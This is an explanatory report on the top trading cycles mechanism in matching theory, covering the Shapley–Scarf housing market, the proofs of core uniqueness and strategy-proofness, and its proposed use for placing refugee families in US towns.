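# Top trading cycles and the matching of refugees to places

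## The problem of assigning places without money

Top trading cycles is a procedure for exchanging indivisible things, such as houses, among people who each hold one and cannot pay each other. The mathematician David Gale devised it, and Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published it in 1974. Economists have since proposed versions of it for deciding which country or town a refugee family should settle in. It belongs to matching theory, the part of economics that studies who gets what when prices do not decide it.

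Matching theorists classify problems by whose preferences count. In a one-sided problem, such as assigning dormitory rooms to students, only one side has preferences. In a two-sided problem, such as matching newly qualified doctors with hospitals, both sides have preferences and either can refuse a match. School admission falls between the two. Pupils have preferences, but a school's ranking of pupils usually comes from rules about siblings and home addresses, so economists tend to treat the seats as objects with a priority order for allocating them. Refugee placement is one-sided if only the families' preferences count, and moves closer to two-sided if local officials may rank the families they could host.

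### Why nobody pays

Few colleges want to auction their dormitory rooms, because the best rooms would go to the highest bidders, who would largely be the students with the richest parents. Public school seats are free by design.

Resettlement places are free too, and the people who need them could hardly afford to bid. Settle In's *The United States Program of Initial Resettlement* (2026), an orientation guide for new arrivals, tells refugees that every service is free and that they should report anyone who asks them for money. According to Switchboard's *Understanding the Program of Initial Resettlement* (2026), the federal government allots $2,000 per person in direct assistance for basics such as rent, utilities and food. In an auction among such families, bids would mostly reflect who had managed to keep some savings.

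Money could also pass between governments. In 1997 the legal scholar Peter Schuck proposed letting states buy and sell their obligations to take refugees. Jones and Teytelboym, in *The Local Refugee Match*, agree with critics who find this trade morally repugnant, but add that their own matching scheme could in principle run alongside it. Their objection to states paying to be rid of people does not cover families paying for a better town, which poverty and the principle of free protection already rule out.

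Assigning places without prices means losing the information that bids give about how much someone wants a place. A ranking shows only the order of preference. If two families rank the same town first, their lists don't show which of them would lose more by going elsewhere. For this reason, the usual standards for a good assignment never require weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

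### The terms, on three people and three towns

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each need a place, and the towns of Hill, Lake and Port have one place each. Each person ranks the towns and each town has a ranked list of the people.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Lake | Hill | Port |
| Ben | Hill | Lake | Port |
| Cleo | Hill | Lake | Port |
| Hill's list | Ada | Cleo | Ben |
| Lake's list | Ben | Ada | Cleo |
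| Port's list | Ben | Ada | Cleo |

The definitions below largely follow Delacrétaz, Kominers and Teytelboym (2019), in *Matching Mechanisms for Refugee Resettlement*.

- Mechanism: a fixed rule that turns everyone's reported preferences into an assignment. "The oldest chooses first, then the next oldest" is a mechanism.
- Strict preference: a ranking without ties. Ada puts Lake above Hill and Hill above Port.
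- Pareto efficiency: nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. An assignment with Ada in Hill and Ben in Lake fails this test, because both would gladly swap.
- Individual rationality: everyone ends with something they like at least as much as what they held at the start (their endowment) or could fall back on. If Ada starts with the place in Hill, a rule that moves her to Port breaks this condition.
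- Strategy-proofness: nobody can ever get a better place by misreporting, whatever the others report. Suppose each town first fills its place from the people who named it as their favourite. Honest Ben loses Hill to Cleo and ends in Port, but if he pretends that Lake is his favourite he gets Lake, so this rule is not strategy-proof.
- Local priorities: a ranking of applicants held by a school, town or country. Hill's list might put Ada first because she has a cousin there.
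- Justified envy: an applicant prefers a place that took someone whom that place ranks lower. If Ben gets Hill and Cleo gets Port, Cleo has justified envy.
- Stability: no applicant and place could both do better, by their own rankings, than they do under the assignment. When every applicant takes up exactly one place, this means no justified envy and no wanted place left empty. Leaving Cleo with nowhere to live while Port stood vacant would be unstable.

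Strategy-proofness is the definition where the exact wording matters most. Write φ for the mechanism, ≻ for everyone's true rankings, and φ(≻)(f) for the town that family f receives when all report truthfully. The mechanism is strategy-proof if no family f has a false report ≻′ such that

φ(≻′, ≻₋f)(f) ≻f φ(≻)(f),

where ≻₋f stands for the other families' reports. In words, f's true ranking never puts the town it could get by lying above the town it gets by honesty. Since the condition must hold for every possible set of rankings, a family needs no knowledge of what the others want and no advice on tactics.

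### Two procedures at work

The simplest mechanism with this property is serial dictatorship, in which people choose one after another in a fixed order. If the order is Ada, Ben, Cleo, then Ada takes Lake, Ben takes Hill, and Cleo gets Port. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report doesn't affect which places are left at their turn, and an honest report gets them the one they most prefer. The result is also Pareto-efficient. Cleo would rather have Hill or Lake, but Ada and Ben each prefer the place they have to Port, so neither would trade with her.

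The result depends heavily on the order, however. If it is reversed, Cleo takes Hill, Ben takes Lake, and Ada gets her last choice. A random draw gives everyone the same chance of going early, although somebody still goes last. Serial dictatorship also makes no use of the towns' lists. In the first run, Ben gets Hill even though Cleo prefers it to her own place and is above him on its list, so Cleo has justified envy.

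Deferred acceptance takes the lists into account. Gale and Shapley published it in 1962, a decade after the American system for placing new doctors in hospitals had begun to use essentially the same method. Applicants propose in order of preference, and each place provisionally keeps those it ranks highest:

1. Ada applies to Lake, while Ben and Cleo both apply to Hill. Hill keeps Cleo for the time being and turns Ben away.
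2. Ben applies to Lake. He stands above Ada on Lake's list, so Ada loses her provisional place.
3. Ada applies to Hill, where she is first on the list. Cleo is out.
4. Cleo applies to Lake, which keeps Ben.
5. Cleo applies to Port, which is free. Nobody has a further application to make, and the provisional places become final.

Ada ends in Hill, Ben in Lake and Cleo in Port. The assignment is stable because any town that someone would prefer to their own has a person it ranks higher. Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof for the applicants, though a town that could misreport its own ranking might sometimes gain by doing so.

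Yet Ada and Ben are each in the other's favourite town. If they swapped, both would be better off and Cleo would still be in Port, which is the same outcome that serial dictatorship produced when Ada chose first. The objection to the swap is that Cleo ranks above Ben on Hill's list and wanted to go there. Trading cycles and deferred acceptance differ mainly on whether such an objection should block an exchange that leaves Cleo no worse off.

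Economists use the word "priority" both for a town's ranking of families, such as Hill's list, and for the order in which families choose. Some authors use the second meaning when they call serial dictatorship a "priority mechanism". First place on Hill's list helps Ada only in Hill, whereas choosing first helps her in every town. This report uses "local priorities" for the towns' rankings and "picking order" for the order in which families choose. If all three towns had the same list, it would work as a picking order, because deferred acceptance would produce the same assignment as serial dictatorship in the order of that list.

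### How a refugee family comes to a particular town

Both procedures need somebody to collect rankings, and in refugee resettlement hardly anybody does.

Resettlement is one form of refugee protection. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Refugee Admissions Program in FY2025 and FY2026* (2026) summarizes the US legal definition of a refugee as a person, typically outside their own country, who cannot or will not return because of persecution, or a well-founded fear of it, on grounds such as race, religion or political opinion. An asylum seeker asks for protection after reaching a country, whereas a resettled refugee gets approval while still abroad and then travels to a country that has agreed to take them. According to the International Rescue Committee, an American resettlement agency, only "a tiny fraction" of refugees are resettled; others go home when it is safe, stay in temporary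 settlements or find asylum in nearby countries.

The distinction matters for placement because the US government assigns resettled refugees to a town before they arrive, but does not do so for people who win asylum after arriving. The Office of Refugee Resettlement's *Placement and Coordination (PC) Program* (2026) leaves them out of initial placement. Other governments, such as Britain's, do move asylum seekers. Since 1999, Britain has sent them away from the south-east of England to "dispersal zones". Jones and Teytelboym complain that it has made no systematic attempt to match people to places.

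For decades the State Department ran placement in the United States. Families applied directly or were referred by the United Nations refugee agency, and security checks and other processing could take 18 to 24 months. Support centres abroad interviewed applicants and, under their agreement with the department (which appears in the court record of *State of Hawaii v. Trump*), had to collect the information resettlement agencies would need to choose a location. Representatives of the agencies (nine non-profit organisations when the Congressional Research Service (2017) described the system) met every week to divide up the incoming cases. An agency that took a case promised to sponsor it and picked the town. Families with relatives or close friends in the country generally went to live near them, within 100 miles of the agency's local office. The limit was 50 miles for everyone else.

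Capacity limited these choices at several levels. The president set a national ceiling each year. The agencies consulted state and local partners and drew up placement plans based on what their local offices could handle, and the State Department decided each agency's share. Plans could fall well short of the political target. The U.S. Department of State's *FY 2023 Notice of Funding Opportunity for Reception and Placement Program* proposed to start from 65,000 arrivals, although the administration's goal was up to 125,000. Each town also had an annual quota, which Delacrétaz and colleagues put at 20 to 200 people. Agencies assigned families about every two weeks and treated each town's two-week share of the quota as a hard limit. A town might also be short of school places or job training, or have no way to support a single parent or a disabled person.

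The system has since come under new control and shrunk. President Trump suspended refugee admissions in January 2025, with case-by-case exceptions. The government admitted 100,034 refugees in fiscal 2024, 38,102 in fiscal 2025 and 10,258 in the first ten months of fiscal 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Refugee admissions to the US are dropping sharply in Trump’s second term* (2026). Refugee Council USA (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the policy, reported in October that the determination for fiscal 2027 allows up to 17,500 refugees, primarily Afrikaners from South Africa, and leaves the suspension in place.

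Placement passed to the Office of Refugee Resettlement, part of the health department, at the end of fiscal 2025. The office now distributes cases among non-profit providers under placement plans that it approves. Those plans give weight to family and friends in the country, available services and overall capacity. Providers are supposed to work out local capacity with state and local partners, looking at housing, health care and labour shortages. A provider either serves the family itself or passes the case to a local organisation, which may work only within 100 miles of its office and inside the same state. The Office of Refugee Resettlement (2025) announced a study of how ready states are for a "state-centered" system in which they would control their own placement recommendations.

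Throughout, families have been asked only whom they know in the United States. Under the old system, refugees who named relatives were almost certain to join them. Beyond that, as Delacrétaz and colleagues found in 2019, the agencies did not collect preferences and had to make informed guesses about where a family would do well. Towns did not rank families either. They could state limits, but could not express a preference for larger families or speakers of a particular language. The current advice in Settle In is that the government decides where newcomers will live and makes every effort to place them near people they know. Holders of special immigrant visas, mainly Afghans and Iraqis who worked for the US government, are an exception within the same programme. They may travel on their own and ask for help at a local office within 90 days, so they can in effect choose their town.

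Refugees are free to move once they arrive, which limits what any assignment can achieve. Mark Hetfield, the chief executive of the resettlement agency HIAS, gave the example of Somali refugees who were settled around the country but then moved to Lewiston, Maine, a town with a weak economy and an established Somali community. Hetfield thought the agencies should have considered their preferences from the start. His account is anecdotal, but it shows the kind of thing that families know and an employment forecast can miss. Departures are also expensive for the towns, which spend heavily on a family in its first weeks. Most refugees, however, stay for many years in the town where the agency placed them, and that town affects their later work and earnings.

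Delacrétaz and colleagues see no obvious logistical obstacle to asking families and local officials what they want. Families could rank towns between approval and departure, and local officials could set their priorities at the start of each fiscal year, when the agencies already review capacity.

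## Gale's procedure in the Shapley–Scarf housing market

In *On Cores and Indivisibility* (1974), Shapley and Scarf imagined a market of n traders who each own one house. Each trader has a use for only one house and ranks all n, including their own. Nobody has money, so a trader can only get a better house by giving up the one they have. *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources* (Sönmez and Ünver, 2009) also applies the model to patients with kidney failure, each of whom has a willing donor and might trade that donor's kidney for a better one.

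An assignment gives every trader exactly one house. Even five traders allow 120 assignments, and Shapley and Scarf wanted to know whether at least one would last if traders were free to make their own deals. Any group can leave the market and redistribute its members' own houses among themselves. The group has good reason to do so if every member would get a better house than the assignment gives them. The core is the set of assignments that give no group such a reason to leave.

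It isn't obvious that the core contains anything. Two traders might agree on a swap, but a third could then tempt one of them away with a better offer, and so on without end. This happens in some markets, including one described below.

### The first proof

Scarf had proved a general theorem in 1967: a game without side payments has a non-empty core if it is "balanced". To see what this means, imagine that each trader can divide their time among several groups. With three traders there are three possible pairs. If each pair is active half the time, every trader belongs to two pairs and their time is fully used. More generally, a collection of groups is balanced if there are non-negative weights δ, one for each group S, such that

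Σ δ_S = 1, summing over the groups S that contain trader i,

for every trader i. The game itself is balanced if it passes a test for every such collection. Take any list of satisfaction levels, one per trader, that each group in the collection could secure for its own members. All the traders together must then be able to reach those levels at once.

Shapley and Scarf therefore had to show that the housing market passes this test. Echenique, Goel and Lee (2022) explain in *Stable allocations in discrete economies* that Shapley and Scarf did this by a kind of rounding. Suppose there are three traders, and each pair can reach its members' target levels by swapping houses. Give each swap a weight of one half. On average, trader 1 then holds half of h2 and half of h3, trader 2 holds half of h1 and half of h3, and trader 3 holds half of h1 and half of h2. Houses cannot be divided, but these fractions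 can be rounded to whole houses, so that trader 1 takes h2, trader 2 takes h3 and trader 3 takes h1. Each trader now has a house they would have received in one of the swaps, so each reaches their target.

With n traders, the weighted average is a table of fractions in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Any such table is a mixture of whole assignments, by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem. Any assignment in the mixture will do, because it gives each trader a house that some group in the collection could have given them.

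This proves that the core is never empty, but it gives little idea of who should get which house. Scarf's theorem is also hard to prove. Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, gave a new proof, but it still needed a generalised version of a topological lemma about dividing a many-dimensional triangle. Both his proof and Scarf's original use path-following algorithms, which can compute an answer but which a trader could not easily follow.

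### Gale's procedure

Gale found a much shorter route. Sobel (2009), in *ReGale*, a review of Gale's work, calls it "elementary and constructive". Suppose from here on that all rankings are strict. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Every trader points to the owner of the house they like best among those still in the market. Traders who like their own house best point to themselves.
2. Wherever the pointers form a closed loop, each trader in the loop takes the house of the person they are pointing to.
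3. Those traders leave the market with their new houses.
4. If anyone remains, the rest start again from step 1.

A loop always exists. If we start with any trader and follow the pointers from one person to the next, the trail never ends, because everybody points to somebody. Since the number of traders is finite, the trail must eventually return to someone it has already passed. The part of the trail between the two visits is a loop. It need not include the trader we started with, and it may consist of one person who wants to keep their own house.

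Two loops can't share a trader, because each trader points to only one person and the loops would be identical from the shared trader onwards. The organiser can clear the loops all at once or one at a time without changing the outcome, because a loop that waits stays intact while its members and the houses they want are still in the market. At least one trader leaves in every round, so n traders need at most n rounds.

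Take five traders who own houses h1 to h5, with these rankings:

| Trader | Owns | Ranking, as far as it matters | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1 | h2 | h2 |
| 2 | h2 | h3 | h3 |
| 3 | h3 | h1 | h1 |
| 4 | h4 | h1, h5, h4 | h5 |
| 5 | h5 | h2, h4, h5 | h4 |

In round one, trader 1 points to 2, trader 2 points to 3, and trader 3 points back to 1. Trader 4 points to 1 and trader 5 points to 2, but nobody points to either of them. Following the pointers from 4 leads to 1, 2, 3 and back to 1, a cycle that does not include 4. Traders 1, 2 and 3 exchange houses and leave the market.

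Only traders 4 and 5 remain in round two. Trader 4's first choice, h1, is gone, so 4 now points to 5, the owner of h5. Trader 5 can no longer get h2 and points to 4. They swap houses, and the procedure ends.

No two of the first three traders could have given each other their first choices. Trader 1 wants trader 2's house, for example, but trader 2 does not want h1. The exchange needs trader 3 as well, so it could not have happened in a market limited to swaps between two people.

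A house leaves the market only when its owner does. Until then the owner can keep it, so nobody ends up with a house they like less than the one they brought.

### Why no group can do better

The proof that Gale's assignment is in the core goes round by round. It shows more than Shapley and Scarf's definition requires, because it rules out even a group in which only one member would gain and none would lose.

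Call Gale's assignment x. Suppose that some group T could share out its own houses in a way, y, that leaves no member worse off than under x and at least one better off. The claim is that every member of T gets the same house under y as under x, which contradicts the assumption that at least one is better off.

Under x, each member of T who left in round one has their favourite house in the whole market. Any other house would be worse, so y must give them the same one.

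Now suppose the claim holds for everybody in T who left before round k, and consider a member i who left in round k. Any house i prefers to the one they received left in an earlier round, because i took the best of what remained in round k. For y to give i such a house, its original owner, j, must also belong to T, since the group can only share out what its members own. But j left before round k, so j gets the same house under y as under x. The owner of that house must be in T as well, and for the same reason also gets the same house as before. Following the loop in this way eventually leads to the trader who took j's house under x. That trader takes it again under y, so i cannot have it. Therefore i cannot do better, and with strict rankings any other house would be worse, so i also gets the same house under both. By induction the claim holds for every round, and nobody in T gains.

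In the example, trader 4 wants h1. Any group that could offer it must include trader 1, who will accept only h2. The group must then also include trader 2, who will accept only h3, and trader 3, who will accept only h1.

The same argument applies to a single trader and to all the traders together. No trader can do better alone, so the assignment is individually rational, and the traders can't improve on it as a whole group, so it is also Pareto-efficient.

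The outcome depends on who owned what at the start. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), the background paper for that year's economics prize, gives an example with four traders and houses A to D. Traders 2 and 3 both prefer B to C. One starts with B and the other with C, and each keeps that house. Traders 1 and 4 end with A and D, their favourites, in either case. The core takes initial ownership as given, however the traders came by it. Refugees have no places of their own to exchange, so any scheme that uses Gale's procedure for them must first specify what each family can trade.

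### When an objection counts

Shapley and Scarf defined the core using what economists call strong domination. A group strongly dominates an assignment if, by trading among themselves, all its members can get houses they strictly prefer. A group weakly dominates an assignment if such trading can leave at least one member better off and none worse off. This condition is easier to meet, so weak domination rules out more assignments. Some authors call the smaller set of remaining assignments the "strict core" or "strong core", and the larger one the "weak core".

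Roth and Postlewaite (1977), in *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, used a market with three traders to show why the choice matters. Traders A, B and C own houses a, b and c, respectively. A ranks the houses c, b, a; B likes a best; and C ranks them b, c, a. Gale's procedure gives all three their first choice, so A gets c, B gets a and C gets b.

Suppose instead that A and B swap houses and C stays at home. B gets their favourite house, a, but A and C would both prefer the three-way exchange. That exchange requires B, who owns the house C wants. B gets a in either case, and so gains nothing by taking part. A and C can't both do better by trading only with each other, because swapping a for c would give C their last choice. The swap between A and B is therefore in the core under strong domination.

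It won't last, though. Once the swap has taken place, A owns b and C still owns c. Each prefers the other's house, and they no longer need B's agreement to exchange. Roth and Postlewaite call an assignment stable if it would still be in the core after the traders had actually moved into their new houses, and the swap between A and B fails this test. (Stability between applicants and places is a different condition.)

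Weak domination rules out the swap from the start, because all three traders, as a group, can move to Gale's assignment without making B worse off. The Academy's paper acknowledges that an indifferent trader like B has no reason to take part, and notes that the definition assumes such traders join in. Roth and Postlewaite's example is a good reason to accept the assumption here, since A and C can complete the move to Gale's assignment without B. Roth and Postlewaite also trace the difficulty to indivisibility. If the traders also had some divisible good, A and C could give B a tiny amount of it, and all three would strictly gain.

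Their main result is that, under strict rankings, the core defined by weak domination contains exactly one assignment, the one that Gale's procedure finds. The induction above proves that this assignment is in the core. A group of traders weakly dominates any other assignment. The group consists of the earliest loop whose members don't all get the houses that Gale's procedure gave them, together with everyone in the earlier loops. These traders own all the houses they need to carry out their part of Gale's assignment. Members of the earlier loops get the same houses under both assignments. Each trader in the remaining loop gets the best house that the earlier loops left over, so nobody loses and at least one gains.

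With five traders, it is easy to check that only one assignment is in the strict core. Unless traders 1, 2 and 3 get h2, h3 and h1, they can leave and trade among themselves to get those houses. That leaves h4 and h5 for traders 4 and 5, who will swap houses if the assignment doesn't already give each the other's. Because there is only one such assignment, an organiser who wants an assignment in the strict core cannot choose whom to favour. Deferred acceptance, by contrast, can produce different stable results depending on which side makes the proposals.

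### Prices without money

A market with prices would also produce Gale's assignment. Suppose each house has a price in tokens, which have no other use. Each trader sells their own house and buys the best one they can afford. Prices and an assignment form a competitive equilibrium if everyone ends with the house they like best among those that cost no more than their own. Roth and Postlewaite proved that when rankings are strict, there is only one competitive equilibrium assignment, and it is the only assignment in the strict core.

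The rounds show what the prices must be. Write p1 for the price of h1, and so on. In the five-trader example, trader 1 has to be able to pay for h2 with the proceeds of h1, so p2 cannot exceed p1. For trader 2 to afford h3, p3 cannot exceed p2, and for trader 3 to afford h1, p1 cannot exceed p3. All three can hold only if the prices are equal. The swap in round two makes p4 equal to p5 for the same reason. Finally, trader 4 prefers h1 to h5 and must be unable to buy it, so p1 has to be higher than p4. Together these conditions give

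p1 = p2 = p3 > p4 = p5.

The prices can be 2 tokens for each of the first three houses and 1 token for each of the other two. Traders 1, 2 and 3 each sell for 2 and buy their favourite for 2. Trader 4 has 1 token, can't afford h1, and buys h5. Trader 5 would like h2 but has only 1 token too, and buys h4. Nobody has a token left over. Any other pair of prices would work as long as the houses from round one cost more, so the equilibrium fixes the assignment but not the exact prices. In Sönmez and Ünver's general rule, houses that leave in the same round get the same price, and those that leave earlier get a higher one.

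The price of a house depends on what the people who want it own, not just on how many people want it. Two traders rank h1 first and only one ranks h3 first, but the two houses cost the same. House h3 is valuable because the one person who wants it, trader 2, owns a house that trader 1 wants, and trader 1 owns h1. Traders 3 and 4 have the same first choice, and trader 3 gets it instead of trader 4 purely because of the houses they started with.

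Gale's procedure works from the traders' rankings alone, so the organiser never has to announce a price. The traders do have to report their rankings truthfully, and Roth proved in 1982 that none of them can gain by lying.

### Ties

This changes if traders can be indifferent between houses. Shapley and Scarf knew that ties could leave the core empty under weak domination, and a market with three traders shows how. A and C both want b most, then their own house, then each other's. B likes a and c equally, and likes both better than b. If A and B swap, C can offer B an equally good deal and gain by it. If B and C swap, A can do the same. If nobody trades, B and either of the others can both gain by swapping. A three-way exchange would give A or C a house they like less than their own. So some group of traders can object to any assignment. Under strong domination, both swaps are in the core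 because B gains nothing by changing partners. Roth and Postlewaite note that the core in this sense is never empty, with or without ties.

Gale's procedure can produce a Pareto-inefficient result if ties are broken in advance, for example with a rule that A points to b whenever A likes b and c equally. Suppose A likes b and c equally, and better than a, while B likes a best and C likes b best. Under the rule, A and B swap and C stays in c. But A would be just as happy in c, which would free b for C, and B would still have a. The opposite rule, under which A points to c, works here but fails if B likes c best and C likes a best. To break the tie well, the organiser has to look at what the others want.

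Indifference also makes prices less reliable. Roth and Postlewaite constructed a four-trader market in which one competitive assignment gives trader 3 a worse house than necessary. Trader 3 could have a better one without leaving anyone else worse off, because trader 1 is indifferent between the two houses involved. Yet no prices support the improved assignment, because all four houses would have to cost the same, and trader 4 would then buy a different one.

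Ties between identical houses are much less of a problem. *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (Klaus, 2026) reports a result by Sandholtz and Tai for markets where houses come in types. Traders rank the types strictly and don't care which house of a given type they get, as with identical dormitory rooms or seats in the same school. In such a market Gale's procedure with fixed tie-breaking is Pareto-efficient again. The failure in the example above required C to prefer b to c while A was indifferent between them, which can't happen if the two houses are identical for everybody. Places in the same town could be treated as identical if families care only about the town.

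With strict rankings, Gale's procedure is the only rule that is individually rational, Pareto-efficient and strategy-proof. This is not always true when some houses are identical. Klaus constructed a different rule with all three properties, which even groups cannot manipulate, for a market where three traders own houses of one type and two own houses of another. A computer search confirmed that no smaller market with two types has such a rule.

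### Traders who own several things

The assumption that everyone owns one thing and wants one thing is harder to give up. Echenique and colleagues show why with three traders who each own a left shoe and a right shoe. Trader 1 starts with L1 and R1, trader 2 with L2 and R2, and trader 3 with L3 and R3. These are all the pairs that each trader likes at least as much as their own:

| Trader | First choice | Second choice | Own pair |
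|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1 and R2 | L3 and R1 | L1 and R1 |
| 2 | L2 and R3 | L2 and R1 | L2 and R2 |
| 3 | L1 and R3 | L3 and R2 | L3 and R3 |

If traders 1 and 2 exchange right shoes, trader 1 gets their first choice and trader 2 their second. Trader 3 can then offer trader 2 a better right shoe, R3, in return for R2, and both gain. This leaves trader 1 with their original pair, but trader 1 can then exchange left shoes with trader 3, which gives trader 3 their first choice and trader 1 their second. Trader 2 now has only their original pair and can offer trader 1 R2 again, which restarts the cycle.

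No other trade leaves all three at least as well off as they were at the start, and if nobody trades, any two of them can improve on that. So the core is empty, even under Shapley and Scarf's original definition, because these rankings have no ties and every objection makes all its members strictly better off. Echenique and colleagues point out that running Gale's procedure once for left shoes and once for right shoes can give an allocation outside the core, even when the value of a pair is just the sum of its two shoes' values.

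They find conditions under which the core is nonempty, at least under strong domination. One is that traders sort items into acceptable and unacceptable and care only about how many acceptable ones they get. This removes the conflict in the shoe market, where each trader cared about particular combinations, but it also discards most of the information in a ranking. A family that needs several places in the same town cares about combinations too, since three places in one town and two in another would split it up.

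## Roth's proof that honesty is safe

If some traders lie about their rankings, the organiser gets an assignment that is in the core for the reported rankings but may not be for the true ones. Traders may also think they have a reason to lie, because someone who asks for a popular house and fails to get it might lose a less popular one that they could have had by asking for it first. In the three-town example, Ben ranked the towns honestly and lost both Hill and Lake this way.

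Roth (1982), in *Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, proved that Gale's procedure is strategy-proof in a market with any number of traders who each own one house. A trader may do as well with a false report as with the true ranking, but never better. Traders may report ties, which the organiser breaks by a rule fixed in advance, such as alphabetical order.

### The proof

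The proof compares two runs of the procedure. Dana reports honestly in one and lies in the other, while everyone else gives the same report in both. The proof depends on two facts about these runs.

The first is that Dana can't affect any loop that forms before she leaves. Her report controls only her own pointer. A loop without her contains only other people's pointers, which are the same in both markets. So the same loops clear and the same people remain, up to the round in which Dana leaves one of the two markets.

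The second is that any chain of pointers leading to Dana stays in place until she leaves. Suppose Eli points to Fay, and Fay points to Dana. Fay likes Dana's house best among those left, and no new houses will be added, so she keeps pointing to Dana as long as Dana remains. Fay can leave only by taking Dana's house, in a loop that includes Dana, so she can't leave before Dana does. For the same reason, Eli can't leave before Fay.

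Now suppose that by lying Dana gets Eli's house. (Her own house is no temptation, since she can always keep it.) There are two cases:

1. Dana leaves the lying run in the same round as the honest run, or later. Until her honest departure the two markets contain the same people, so Eli's house is still there when she leaves honestly. She takes the best house on offer in that round, which is Eli's or one she likes better.
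2. Dana leaves the lying run earlier. The loop that gives her Eli's house goes from Dana to Eli and then along some chain of pointers back to Dana. In that round of the honest run, the same people are present and all pointers except Dana's are the same, so the chain from Eli to Dana exists there too. It stays in place until she leaves. Eli's house is therefore still on offer when she does, and again she takes the best one available.

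Either way, she gains nothing by lying. She loses nothing by pointing at her favourite first, because the people she would need for an exchange she likes less cannot trade until she does.

### Trader 4 and the house out of reach

In the five-trader example, trader 4 ranks the houses h1, h5, h4 and receives h5. Trader 4 cannot get h1 with any report, because traders 1, 2 and 3 point to one another in round one whatever trader 4 does, and they leave with h1, h2 and h3. Trader 4 then gets whichever of h4 and h5 the report ranks higher, so an honest report leads to h5, which trader 4 prefers.

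A lemma in Roth's paper gives a quicker test. If a trader can get a house with some report, they can also get it by ranking that house first. Trader 4 already ranks h1 first and doesn't get it, so they can't get it with any other report.

A small change to the example shows why waiting does no harm. Suppose trader 5's favourite were h4. Trader 4 could then get h5 in round one by asking for it. But trader 4 can safely ask for h1 in round one, because trader 5 will keep pointing to trader 4, and they can swap in round two.

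Roth compared his theorem with his earlier result about marriage markets, where two separate groups pair off. The core of such a market is never empty either, but no procedure for reaching it makes honesty safe for both groups. A procedure can make honesty safe for one group, as deferred acceptance does for applicants. If people pair off within a single group, as roommates do, the core may be empty. The housing market avoids both problems because it allows longer exchanges. Roth suspected that some general principle lay behind these differences. Tayfun Sönmez found one in 1999, and *Pair-efficient reallocation of indivisible objects* (Ekici, 2024) summarises it. Across a wide class of allocation problems, a mechanism can be strategy-proof, Pareto-efficient and individually rational only if the core is essentially a single assignment.

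### Lying in groups

Friends might still gain by coordinating their reports. For example, if trader 3 pretends to want h4, the pointers run from 3 to 4, 4 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 back to 3. Trader 4 gets h1, but trader 3 gives up a first choice and receives h4.

Charles Bird argued in 1984 that no group of traders can misreport their preferences so that every member gains. In a stronger version of his result, no group can misreport so that even one member gains without another losing. Neither version covers bribes. If trader 4 could pay trader 3 enough outside the market, both might be happy with the lie.

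Bird's conclusion was right, but Sandholtz and Tai (2024), in *Group Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, found a mistake in his proof. Bird claimed that a trader can get a better house only if someone from an earlier loop switches to a house that left in a later one. In their counterexample, traders 1, 2 and 3 want h2, h3 and h1 respectively and trade in a loop, while trader 4 would like h3 but keeps h4. If trader 2 falsely asks for h1, traders 1 and 2 swap. Trader 3 can no longer get h1 and trades with trader 4, who gets h3. Trader 4 does better even though trader 2 switched to a house from the same loop, not a later one.

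With that possibility added, the weaker version follows quickly. The member of the lying group who would leave first if everyone were honest can gain only if someone who leaves earlier lies, but nobody in the group leaves earlier. A post on Roth's blog, *A 40 year old proof about top trading cycles is corrected* (2024), suggests that the error may have lasted so long because the result was true and others had proved it in different ways.

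A strategy-proof mechanism can still be manipulated by a group. Suppose three people choose houses in turn, and the first chooser's report about their least favourite house determines who goes second. The first chooser gets their favourite house regardless, so they can't gain by lying, but they can lie to help a friend. Economists call such a mechanism "bossy", because someone can change what others get without changing what they get themselves. Klaus notes that, with strict rankings, a mechanism is immune to group manipulation exactly when it is strategy-proof and not bossy.

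### The only mechanism with all three properties

In 1994 Jinpeng Ma proved that, in the housing market with strict rankings, top trading cycles is the only mechanism that is strategy-proof, Pareto-efficient and individually rational. If any one of these conditions is dropped, other mechanisms also qualify.

If individual rationality were not required, the organiser could use serial dictatorship, which is strategy-proof and Pareto-efficient but ignores who owns what. If trader 4 chooses first and trader 5 second, they take h1 and h2, so trader 1 loses h1 and can't have h2 either.

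If Pareto efficiency were not required, the organiser could forbid trade altogether. Nobody could gain by lying, because the mechanism would ignore all reports, and nobody would end up worse off than they started. But in the five-trader example, all five would be worse off than under Gale's procedure.

Without strategy-proofness there are many possibilities, and some look quite reasonable. For example, the organiser could list all the assignments that leave nobody worse off than at the start, let trader 1 narrow the list to those with the best house for trader 1, then let trader 2 do the same, and so on. The result is always individually rational and Pareto-efficient. Now take three traders with these rankings:

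| Trader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h2 | h1 | h3 |
| 2 | h3 | h2 | h1 |
| 3 | h2 | h1 | h3 |

Trader 1 gets h2, trader 2 gets h3, and trader 3 gets h1. But suppose trader 3 falsely reports the ranking h2, h3, h1, thereby refusing h1. Trader 1 can then no longer get h2, because that would require trader 3 to take h1. Trader 1 keeps h1, traders 2 and 3 swap, and trader 3 gets h2. Under this mechanism, a trader can therefore get a better house by pretending that an acceptable one is unacceptable.

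The proof of Ma's theorem also depends on a report that ranks the trader's favourite house first and their own second. Ekici and Yenmez (2026) set out the main step in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*. Suppose a mechanism has all three properties, and trader 1 wants trader 2's house, trader 2 wants trader 3's, and trader 3 wants trader 1's, h1. Suppose also that the mechanism doesn't carry out this loop, and that trader 3 is one of those who don't get the house they want.

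1. Trader 3 changes the report to h1 first and h3 second. By strategy-proofness this can't secure h1, so by individual rationality trader 3 keeps h3.
2. Trader 2 therefore can't have h3. Trader 2 now reports h3 first and h2 second, and keeps h2 for the same reason.
3. Trader 1 can't have h2, makes the corresponding report, and keeps h1. That leaves trader 3 with h3 and trader 2 with h2.

All three now hold their own houses although each wants the next person's, which violates Pareto efficiency. The mechanism must therefore carry out every loop that Gale's procedure finds in round one. The same argument then applies to the loops in round two, and so on.

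### Asking for less efficiency

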